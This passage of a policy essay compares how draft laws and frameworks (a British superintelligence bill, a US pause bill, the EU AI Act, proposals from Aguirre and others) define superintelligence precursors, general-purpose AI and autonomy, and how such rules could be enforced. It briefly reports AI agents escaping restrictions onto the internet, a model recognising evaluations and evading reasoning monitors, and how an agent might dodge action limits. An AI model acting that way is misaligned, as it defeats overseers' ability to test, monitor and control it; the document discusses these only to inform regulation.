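Under section 7, work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills counts as facilitating superintelligence. Individuals can get up to life in prison, and companies can be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that superintelligence was close, only that the developer set out to make a model better at, say, breaking into networks on its own. Investigators can establish that intent from training data and company emails.

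The difficulty is that some of the skills are ordinary commercial ones. The money skill is the ability to "obtain, control or direct financial assets, credit, or revenue-generating activity" on a scale sufficient to acquire services, staff or other resources. An investment firm's trading program arguably has this skill already if it adapts to the market and trades without human approval, and the firm's engineers work to improve it. High-risk technology includes vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm", and most vehicles fit that description. A program that designed delivery robots with little human direction might also count. A developer accused of intentional development could not defend the work on the grounds that it was meant to be beneficial or was an adjunct to other research.

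The one protection for such firms would be that section 5 covers a skill only if getting better at it is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity to an ASI system". A judge could well decide that better trading returns do not meet that test. But the same section requires the home secretary to list all four skills, so a prosecutor would argue that Parliament had already settled the question.

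Developers of general-purpose systems would have a different problem, because skills overlap. A model that is good at finding software errors is likely to be good at finding the ones hackers can exploit. Section 13 of the draft therefore requires precautions against capabilities that could produce "transferable gains" in a precursor skill. Developers would have to screen their training data and avoid rewarding the skills during training. The regulations would apply to people "developing AI systems", which is broad enough to include the developer of an adaptive spellchecker, though the burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk.

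The draft is stricter still about using AI to do AI research, which it calls a "precursor accelerant". Anyone who intentionally works on this commits an offense with the same penalties as building superintelligence. The ban covers AI that does a substantial part of the research without a person approving each important stage in advance, whether or not the research is on general-purpose models. A medical software company that let a program on its own design and test thousands of models for reading X-rays could be covered, unless a court found that the work did nothing to bring superintelligence closer.

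Casar told reporters that the American bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan, however, reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. This difference matters a great deal because a regulator can watch for a warning sign while the product stays on sale.

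*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does describe AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet without permission and worked together to break the company's restrictions, as well as AI that people have used to create new viruses. If these examples are sound and the precursor list is a ban, the bill covers some current models. Sanders and Casar might well accept that, but they could no longer present the bill as aimed only at machines that don't exist yet.

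Precursors do answer the lawyer's objection, because investigators can look for them today. That also means they cover existing systems, and a few of the British precursors cover narrow systems too.

### Presumptions and a halt

Under section 8 of ControlAI's draft, a developer can commit the offense through recklessness, which requires a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. The draft presumes that risk if the work has materially improved a precursor skill, so the prosecutor can prove the improvement instead of the risk. The prosecutor must still show that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. Breaking the government's rules on precautions is enough to show this unless there is evidence to the contrary.

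The British presumption is fairer to developers of narrow AI than MIRI's, which gives them no way to argue that a training run was harmless. It is also harder to apply, because it depends on a "material improvement", while MIRI's depends on a number that inspectors can check. Section 13 defines a material improvement as whatever a person with expertise in evaluating AI would consider a meaningful increase, so in a disputed case each side would hire its own expert.

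Models sometimes acquire skills their developers didn't intend, so the British draft also requires a self-reporting scheme. A developer who had taken the prescribed precautions and found an unexpected hacking ability could report it with less fear of prosecution. Without the scheme, the law would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

The American bill defines superintelligence by what it can do, but the part that would take effect first, a temporary pause on "advanced AI", relies on compute and needs no evidence about capability. According to Stan's account of the section-by-section summary, the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. By the rule of thumb for language models, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach that threshold when trained on about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is ten times MIRI's limit and equal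 to the EU's.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Most medical models are far too small to be affected. But the definition Stan reports depends only on compute, so the pause would also stop work on a protein or weather model above the compute threshold. Meanwhile, a developer could keep improving models just below the threshold. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate MIRI's paper cites, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

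The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That condition has no fixed date, so Congress could prolong the pause without voting to do so if it was slow to fund the department. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

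The British draft does allow a halt based on capability. The home secretary could order a developer to stop if a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security, even if the developer had broken no rule. Each order could last up to six months and be renewed. To use this power well, the home secretary would need to know how capable the model was.

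### Testing a model before it is finished

Testing a finished model comes too late for a ban on development, so enforcers need results before training starts, or at least during it.

Before training a large model, developers can train a series of smaller ones, measure how performance rises with compute, and extend the trend to the planned size. This works fairly well for the average error in predicting text, but it is less reliable for particular skills, which are what matter for the law. During training, developers can save copies of the model at intervals and test each one, as Scholefield and her co-authors propose.

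Tests on an unfinished model tend to underestimate the finished system, which will have post-training and tools. A half-trained model that fails to break into a test network might succeed after reinforcement learning and with access to a command line. Careful testers therefore give the model extra training in the dangerous skill to see how good it could become. Read literally, section 7 of the British draft would make this a crime, since the training is designed to improve a precursor skill. The draft has no exception for safety testing, and section 7 also binds the government, so it would cover the government's own testers.

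Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network has the skill, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or given it too little time. A success is therefore enough to apply a ban on systems with that ability, while a developer who wants to show that a system is legal can only offer failed attempts. Some abilities in the definitions can't be tested directly, because nobody can let a system try to overthrow a government. Testers have to test parts of the task, such as hacking or persuasion, and judge from the results whether the system could do the whole task.

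The state of testing in late 2026 makes all this harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR (2026) tracks how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on the time a skilled person needs for it. On METR's mostly software tasks, the figure was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months, faster than the UN panel estimated in July.

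Part of the difficulty is practical. A 27-hour task takes a skilled person 27 hours, so measuring human performance for comparison gets more expensive as models improve. METR also finds that on coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Once a model beats everyone in the comparison, evaluators can no longer use it to measure how far ahead the model is. This is a particular problem for the American definition, which depends on the level of human performance.

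The pace also makes any result go out of date sooner. At METR's rate, the figure grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months, and about tenfold in a year. Even though the British draft requires the government to review its assessment of the precautions at least every six months, the figure could more than triple between reviews.

Suppose, for illustration, that negotiators decided a model becomes dangerous when it can do a month of skilled work, about 167 hours, and that they wanted a year's warning. They would have to set the limit at about 17 hours, which the best public models have already passed. METR's tasks are mostly software, so the numbers don't transfer to hacking or persuasion, but a treaty that took a year to negotiate would face the same kind of problem with any skill that grew as quickly.

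Models can also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs than before that the model recognized when it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers therefore have to consider whether a low score reflects the limits of a model's abilities or only how it behaved in the test, and under a capability ban the answer has legal consequences. These findings do not show that Astra hid any abilities.

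The British draft would let inspectors test a system without the developer watching and would forbid the developer to keep the test questions. These rules would make it harder for a company to train its model to pass, but would help less with a model that recognizes a test from the nature of the task. The British government has not adopted the ban. In October, however, it proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

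## The case for defining generality in words

A chatbot can do many more kinds of tasks than a program that reads X-rays. MIRI's compute limit captures that difference only indirectly. The British bill's list of dangerous skills doesn't account for it, so the list could cover an investment firm's trading program. Drafters could instead limit the scope clause to models that can do a wide range of tasks, which would exclude narrow models of any size.

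Like a ban based on capability, such a clause would let the carmaker train its driving system without needing an exemption, and it wouldn't weaken as algorithms improved.

Generality is also easier to foresee than danger. Developers train speech recognizers on recordings and transcripts, and chatbots on much of the public web. An inspector who sees the data before training starts can usually tell which kind of model will result, even though nobody can tell how good the chatbot will be at hacking.

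The EU's AI Act, a binding law, already works this way. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its use. The Council and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and the final Act regulates those models by their capabilities. The Commission has been able to enforce that chapter since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

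### The EU's definition, phrase by phrase

The definition, number 63 in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is a single sentence that begins with "an AI model". Article 3 defines an AI system but not an AI model, so the Act relies on the usual technical meaning. Because the definition covers models, the duties fall on the company that develops the model, even if other companies build the products.

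The next phrase is "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The phrase follows the words "including where", so it is an example rather than a condition, and a model that became general by some other route would still qualify. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this an extending definition, one that expressly includes things a reader might otherwise leave out.

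The definition's two core requirements are that a model show "significant generality" and be able to do "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. "Competently" excludes a model that attempts many tasks and fails at most of them. "Distinct" prevents anyone from counting one task many times, for example by treating cat recognition and dog recognition as separate abilities. Because the test is what the model can do, a company can't make a general model count as narrow by selling it only as a legal assistant. But Article 3 doesn't define "significant", "wide" or "distinct", even though the distinction between general and narrow AI depends on them.

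The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", whether customers download the model or use it over the internet. It also requires that the model "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". This requirement probably adds little, since developers can build almost any model with a wide range of abilities into many products.

The sentence ends with an exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Recital 97*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, limits the exception to models whose sole purpose at that stage is such work. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that keeping a model in-house doesn't necessarily exempt it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model used only internally still counts as placed on the market if that use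 is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

This exception is reasonable in a law about products, but it would be a serious mistake in a treaty to prevent superintelligence, because it exempts the stage of development the treaty is supposed to control. A laboratory could train a model of any capability and stay within the exception as long as it used the model only for research. Negotiators who borrowed the EU's definition would have to leave out its last clause.

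### Products and the most powerful models

Article 3(66) separately defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can "serve a variety of purposes", whether people use it directly or developers build it into something else. A chatbot app usually meets both conditions. A spellchecker that sends text to a large model hosted elsewhere meets only the first, so it is an ordinary AI system, though the large model's developer has duties under the chapter on general-purpose models. Other parts of the Act may apply to the spellchecker, depending on its use.

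A treaty could copy this arrangement to control the development of a powerful model without inspecting every product that uses it.

Generality alone doesn't distinguish frontier AI from weaker systems. A small chatbot that can run on a laptop may summarize, translate, write simple code and answer questions about history. That is a wide range of tasks by most standards, but governments don't need a treaty to protect themselves from such a chatbot. A frontier AI treaty therefore also needs a test of how capable a general model is.

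The European Commission's *Article 51* creates a stricter tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Taken literally, this standard changes as the leading models improve, as does the usual definition of frontier AI. Article 51 partly avoids this problem by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change the threshold.

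Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so a weather model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not enter the stricter tier, and its developer would have no classification to contest. The American bill's pause on advanced AI uses the same compute threshold but makes no exception for narrow models.

### How the Commission applies the words

Companies needed to know before the duties began in August 2025 whether they were covered. That July, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), in which it conceded that the definition gives developers no specific criteria for checking their own models. The Commission also thought it impossible to list precisely the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to do.

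It used compute instead, together with the kind of output. A model should count as general-purpose if both of these are true:

- its training took more than 10²³ FLOP;
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can make images or video from text.

The compute figure comes from the Act's preamble, where legislators wrote that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count as general. By the rule of thumb for language models, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission set the output condition because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It includes image and video generators because they can make many different things, though it accepts that their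 range is usually narrower.

The Commission's earlier working paper was stricter, suggesting a threshold of 10²² FLOP and a presumption that developers would have to rebut, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The final version raised the threshold tenfold and reduced the presumption to an "indicative criterion". The guidelines explain that universities and non-profit groups had trained the smaller models behind the earlier figure only for research, so those models weren't typical of the ones the Act is meant to cover. A change of this size in a few months suggests that there was little basis for choosing a particular number.

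The written definition still takes precedence over the number. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that doesn't meet it is still general-purpose if it has a wide range of abilities. The Commission expects both cases to be rare. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Commission appears not to have revised the guidelines since. Its page on Article 51, which shows the law as amended to July 27, 2026, still refers readers to them.

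The guidelines give eight examples of large narrow models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the indicative figure. None of them meets the definition if it can do only the task it was built for.

| What the model does | Does it meet the indicative criterion? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes |
| Generates speech from text | Yes |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes |
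| Generates music from text prompts and lyrics | Yes |
| Generates sound effects, including poor-quality speech | Yes |
| Plays chess or video games | No |
| Models weather or other physical systems | No |

Six of the eight examples meet the criterion, so the verbal definition is what exempts most of them. It isn't clear why the Commission thinks the two image-repair models meet the criterion, since neither makes an image from text. If the Commission can apply its own two-part test in a way that puzzles readers, inspectors from rival governments would probably do no better.

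### A transcription model, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a model to transcribe recorded speech, using 10²⁴ FLOP, and sells access to it in Europe.

1. The company has put the model on the market, so the exception for research and prototyping no longer applies.
2. Training took 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than 10²³.
3. The model produces text, which is language. It therefore meets the indicative criterion, and the starting assumption is that it is general-purpose.
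4. The Commission then looks at what the model can do. If it can competently do nothing but transcribe speech, it is not a general-purpose model, and the duties in that chapter don't apply.

The 10²⁵ presumption does not apply. The result would be the same if the company trained a successor with a hundred times the compute, as long as the successor could still only transcribe. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have had to approve the first model in advance, and the successor would be illegal without an exemption.

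The fourth step is easy only because the example is so simple. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech model released in 2022, also translates speech into English and identifies the language, but most people would still call it narrow. A company could add meeting summaries, then answers to questions about what people said, then drafts of the emails they promised to send. The model would then be an office assistant that takes its input as sound. It would have become general-purpose at some point along the way, but the company could not determine when from either the Act or the guidelines.

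The Commission can tolerate this because it has discretion and a court can correct its decisions. The enforcement reported so far also concerns easier cases. According to Uuk, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents, and both companies clearly make general-purpose models.

### What other governments have written

If many countries already defined general-purpose AI in similar words, treaty negotiators could start from the common wording. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined how similar the definitions are. The twenty jurisdictions include the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya, and none is home to a developer of frontier models.

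Five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills between June 8 and July 30, 2026, working from the original texts. They kept documents that either defined general-purpose AI (or a recognized part of it, such as generative AI) or responded to risks specific to it. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The team compared every definition against six features: large scale, ability to do many kinds of tasks, training on vast unlabeled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and potential for high impact.

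Of the 101 documents found, 42 define the class, and they contain 52 definitions. More than two-thirds of the definitions don't mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. Twenty-seven define "generative AI" and only eight define "general-purpose AI". Governments mostly describe what the models produce, such as text and images, and not how much they can do. Eighteen definitions have none of the six features.

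Binding law is even less helpful. Of the twenty binding documents, only five define the class: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI law and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in courts. The rest impose duties without defining the models of concern. This often works because the group covered is already known. A bank regulator, for example, knows which banks it supervises. A treaty on AI development would have no such existing group.

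The team chose the jurisdictions partly for the languages its members could read, so the sample isn't representative, and it relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean, German, Hebrew and Arabic. The study's six features come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why only the EU has all six. Counting definitions of "generative AI" also makes the results more likely to show a focus on outputs. When the researchers left out the twelve documents that rely only on such a definition, they still found that governments mostly regulated uses and outputs. The study didn't cover military and national security rules.

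The study leaves out the United States and China, which is its most important limitation for a frontier treaty. It shows that the likely supporting members of a treaty have no common definition, but negotiators would still have to find out what those two countries could accept.

### Choosing words for a treaty

"Generative AI" would be a poor choice for the scope clause, even though it is the term governments define most often. A spellchecker that rewrites awkward sentences generates text, so the clause would cover it, but it would leave out a general model that doesn't generate content. Schwab and colleagues point to Singapore's framework, which goes by output alone and so includes small generative tools but excludes such models.

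The EU's core phrase, a wide range of distinct tasks performed competently, is better suited to the purpose. But it would be new to most of the countries signing, and they would also need to agree on whether it describes models or systems. Half of the 52 definitions describe a model, only four describe a system in the EU's sense, and many of the others don't specify. Without that agreement, a government couldn't tell whether the treaty restricted the company that trained a model or the hospital that used it.

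The two jurisdictions that add a compute threshold to their definitions disagree about the number and about its role. South Korea's figure is 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also the figure in California's SB 53. In Korea it is one of three conditions that a model must meet together, the others being a test of whether the model is state of the art and a test of severity. In simplified form, leaving out the power to designate models, the rules look like this:

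EU: general-purpose, and high-impact (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP)

South Korea: above 10²⁶ FLOP, and state of the art, and severe enough

Training a language model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the rule of thumb. The EU would presume that the model belongs in the stricter tier, while in South Korea it would fall outside the class, even if it were more capable than any larger model.

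Negotiators could not settle this gap just by picking a number in between, because the two rules would go wrong in different ways. The EU's presumption tends to include too many general models, though developers can rebut it. South Korea's three conditions tend to include too few, and a model below the compute figure stays outside however dangerous it is. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI's paper cites, the tenfold difference between the thresholds equals about two years of progress. For a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, the EU's structure seems safer, but a government that worried more about foreign interference in its industry would have reason to prefer South Korea's.

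Schwab and colleagues raise a more general difficulty with definitions in words. Governments can align their rules if they use a number or a power to designate models, but not if they ask whether a model fits a description. Two states can adopt the same wording and apply it differently for years. The EU's court can settle such disagreements among its members, but a treaty would have no comparable court unless the parties created one. The parties would probably also need equally authoritative English and Chinese texts.

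Worked examples would reduce the problem. The Commission's examples have limited legal weight because they are in non-binding guidelines, but the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to read a treaty's terms together with its annexes. If the parties put thirty or forty examples in an annex, including a few awkward ones like the speech model that drafts emails, a government would find it much harder to argue that its new chatbot is a transcription tool. The annex would need regular additions, since the awkward cases in 2030 are unlikely to be the same as in 2026.

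### Can anyone measure generality?

Negotiators who distrusted words might try to turn generality into a number. The simplest way is to count tasks. The parties agree on a list of N tasks and a passing score c, and test the model on each. If sᵢ is its score on task i, its generality is the share of tasks it passes:

G = (number of tasks with sᵢ ≥ c) ÷ N

The treaty would then cover any model whose G reached some level g.

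Suppose a medical model that can also do a few other things is tested on ten tasks, each scored out of 100. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading scans | 95 |
| Drafting medical reports | 85 |
| Answering patients' questions | 80 |
| Translating | 75 |
| Summarizing documents | 75 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 45 |
| Writing software | 40 |
| Analyzing contracts | 35 |
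| Playing chess | 10 |
| Making images | 0 |

With a passing score of 70, the model passes five tasks and G is 50%. With a passing score of 80, it passes three and G is 30%. Both passing scores are sensible, but if the treaty covered models with a G of at least 40%, it would cover this one only under the first. The choice of task list matters just as much. The same model would look very general on a list of ten kinds of medical work and narrow on a list of ten kinds of office work.

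Negotiators could use published benchmarks, the standard tests that AI researchers use, instead of writing their own list. The Commission has left open the possibility of using them to decide whether a model is general-purpose. MMLU, a well-known benchmark from 2020, has questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. But every question is multiple choice, so a system could do well in all 57 subjects and still be able to do only one kind of task. A useful measure would have to combine tests of many kinds of tasks. Developers could also train a model to score just below the limit on enough tests to avoid being classified as general-purpose.

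Another approach is to test how well a model learns something new. In 2019 François Chollet argued that skill at any particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. For a treaty, inspectors could give the model unfamiliar tasks with a few examples of each and count how many it learned. This seems closer to what people mean by generality, since a chatbot can often follow the rules of a newly invented game, while an image recognizer can't take in the instructions. It also removes the need for a fixed list. The inspectors would still have to decide how unfamiliar the tasks should be, how many examples to give and how many successes to require, and they would need a constant supply of secret tasks that both governments considered fair.

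Computer scientists have also tried to define the idea without any list at all. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to score an agent by its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is how well the agent does in it, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Even if someone could, the score would depend on the programming language used to measure length, and changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Inspectors couldn't use the formula, but it shows that even very abstract measures involve a choice.

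All of these measures need an arbitrary cut-off. This is the usual objection to them, but it is weak on its own, since a compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is also arbitrary, as was the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The more serious difference is how much work remains once the parties agree on a number. With a compute limit, they only have to check one quantity, which a developer can estimate before training. With a limit on measured generality, they must also agree on the tasks, the passing scores and the share of tasks a model must pass to count as general, run the tests on a model that already exists, and renegotiate whenever the tasks go out of date.

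## The case for making autonomy part of the definition

A model can be general and very capable and still do nothing until somebody asks it a question. Some researchers think governments should worry mainly about systems that also act on their own. They argue that the danger comes from the combination of generality, capability and autonomy, so a treaty's scope clause should cover systems that have all three.

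In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out a detailed version of this argument. He names three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at mental work). A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at one task and can't attempt another. A brilliant chatbot without tools can advise on almost anything, but a person has to carry out the advice. In each case people keep some control over the result, because they know what the system will work on or because it can't act without them. A system with all three properties at a high level could replace people entirely, and Aguirre doubts that anyone could control one that outperformed the best human experts.

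The argument is strongest for the risk of losing control of AI and weaker for misuse. A terrorist could ask a question-answering system how to make a virus more infectious and then act on the answer himself, so the system can be dangerous without autonomy. Aguirre concedes in a note that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

### Tiers based on three properties

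Aguirre bases his outright ban on compute rather than the three properties because, he writes, definitions of prohibited development should be "as crisp as possible". He would cap the compute behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, counting both training and running the model, and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The first cap is a thousand times MIRI's limit and a hundred times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The second is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit calculations continuously. If a developer used a large model to train a smaller one, the large model's training would count too, so the developer couldn't evade the cap by copying skills between models. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would agree on the caps, and a new international agency would oversee them.

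Below the caps, the three properties decide how strictly national regulators treat a system.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
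| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and a permanent off switch |
| RT-4 | Over either compute cap | Ban | Ban |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Aguirre would add strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so the developer would pay for any harm even if it took reasonable care. A developer could avoid this liability by showing an approved auditor that its system was weak, narrow or passive. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas under the British bill the prosecutor has to show that a dangerous skill improved.

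His definitions are short enough to apply. A system has strong autonomy if it performs, or "can easily be made to perform", tasks with many steps or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. Strong generality requires a wide range of uses, competence at tasks the developer did not deliberately train for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. Applying these definitions to four familiar systems gives the following results.

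| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier as good as a specialist | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| MuZero, a game-playing program | Weak | Strong | Strong | RT-2 |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot without tools | Weak | Strong | Weak | RT-1 |
| Coding agent built on an expert-level general model | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 |

The classifier would drop to RT-0 if it were worse than a specialist. In either case, its developer could train it without permission, using any amount of compute up to the cap. Makers of narrow AI would therefore fare better than under MIRI's draft.

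Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go, shogi and dozens of video games, as both general and intelligent. Its autonomy is presumably weak, because its actions matter only inside a game. Oddly, the scheme would still require its developer to register before training, but would not require this of GPT-4's developer. DeepMind also trained MuZero separately for each game, so one could argue that it used a single method to produce many narrow players.

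The chatbot is the hardest to place. Aguirre rated GPT-4 below expert level but rated OpenAI's later model o3 at that level, so a good chatbot today is strong in two properties and belongs in RT-2. But if a programmer can easily turn the chatbot into an agent, it is also strong in autonomy under Aguirre's definition. Even though its users see only a chat window, it then belongs in RT-3 with the coding agent.

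### Degrees of agency

A clause on autonomy needs some way to measure it, and researchers do not even agree on what an agent is. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two leading companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a large language model directs its own process and use of tools. A self-driving car arguably fits OpenAI's definition, but it fits Anthropic's only if a language model controls it. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree, with five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time.

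Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn a similar idea into scores from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality. They adapt their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 3 a system does most tasks independently but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. A financial program that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to goals that the system must break into many parts and balance against each other.

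They apply the scales to four systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, scores 3 for autonomy, the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Waymo's self-driving car scores 4 and also beats Claude on efficacy. A treaty clause based only on autonomy would therefore cover the car before the general-purpose agent. Claude scores highest of the three on generality, with 3 to Waymo's 2 and AlphaGo's 1, which supports Aguirre's case for considering the properties together.

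Using these scores to set the treaty's scope would also require fine judgments. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, has the same generality score as Claude with tools and scores one step lower on each of the other three scales. If the treaty's line fell between them, a dispute over a single step could decide whether a product was legal.

Other researchers grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, from a user who operates the system to one who only observes it. At the fourth level, the agent asks for help only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs approval. At the fifth, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The scale is easy to understand, but a system's level may depend on a setting. A company could sell a coding agent that asks the user before each important step and let customers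 turn the questions off.

Developers can also design systems to fall just below any cut-off. *Mind The Gap* (2026), which uses a different scale of levels, warns that a rule limited to levels 4 and 5 would in effect exempt level 3. Level 3 systems already plan and carry out multi-step actions using tools, and lack only persistence.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes counting an agent's actions instead of measuring its training compute. Osogami argues that training compute is a poor guide to agents' capabilities because much of their reasoning ability comes from computation they do while running. An agent may try out many plans before choosing one, and giving it more time to do so can make it more capable without new training. A limit on the number of actions would apply regardless of how the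 developer made the agent capable.

The rule in its simplest form works upward from experience. Suppose regulators know that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. They then allow agents to take T actions in a row:

safe record at T − 1 actions → permission for T actions

If an agent could take only 100 actions before a person had to step in, and it needed 250 to repair a program, someone would have to step in after the 100th and the 200th. Osogami thinks regulators must forbid sequences of thousands or millions of optimized actions unless they can be sure the risk stays low enough. One advantage of limiting actions is that inspectors would not have to understand everything happening around the agent, since its actions are easier to record than their effects.

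The obvious problem is defining a single action. One command can start a program that sends a million emails. An agent could also save its notes at action 100, wait for an inattentive employee to click "approve", and carry on. Osogami objects to limits on run-time computation because one run can store its results for another to use, and a similar objection applies to his own rule.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on agents that obey international agreements, offers wording closer to what a treaty needs. It describes AI agents as systems that people can instruct in natural language and that then pursue difficult goals in complex environments without detailed further instructions, using tools or planning. This excludes thermostats and conventional trading programs. But a developer could try to avoid the definition by building an agent that takes its goals as computer code rather than natural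 language.

### How the rules of 2026 describe agents

Governments have begun to write rules and proposals for agents, mostly without measuring autonomy. On July 3, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* with banks and technology firms. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is aimed at agents that can act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit, and not at systems that only make recommendations for a person to review. Checkpoints would verify and record each proposed action before the agent carries it out, to keep the agent within set mandates and risk limits (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2026).

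The distinction between acting and recommending is clear, and it suits banking. A simple trading program might count as an agent, but a financial regulator may well want to check its orders anyway. In a frontier AI treaty, the same wording would cover thousands of programs that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

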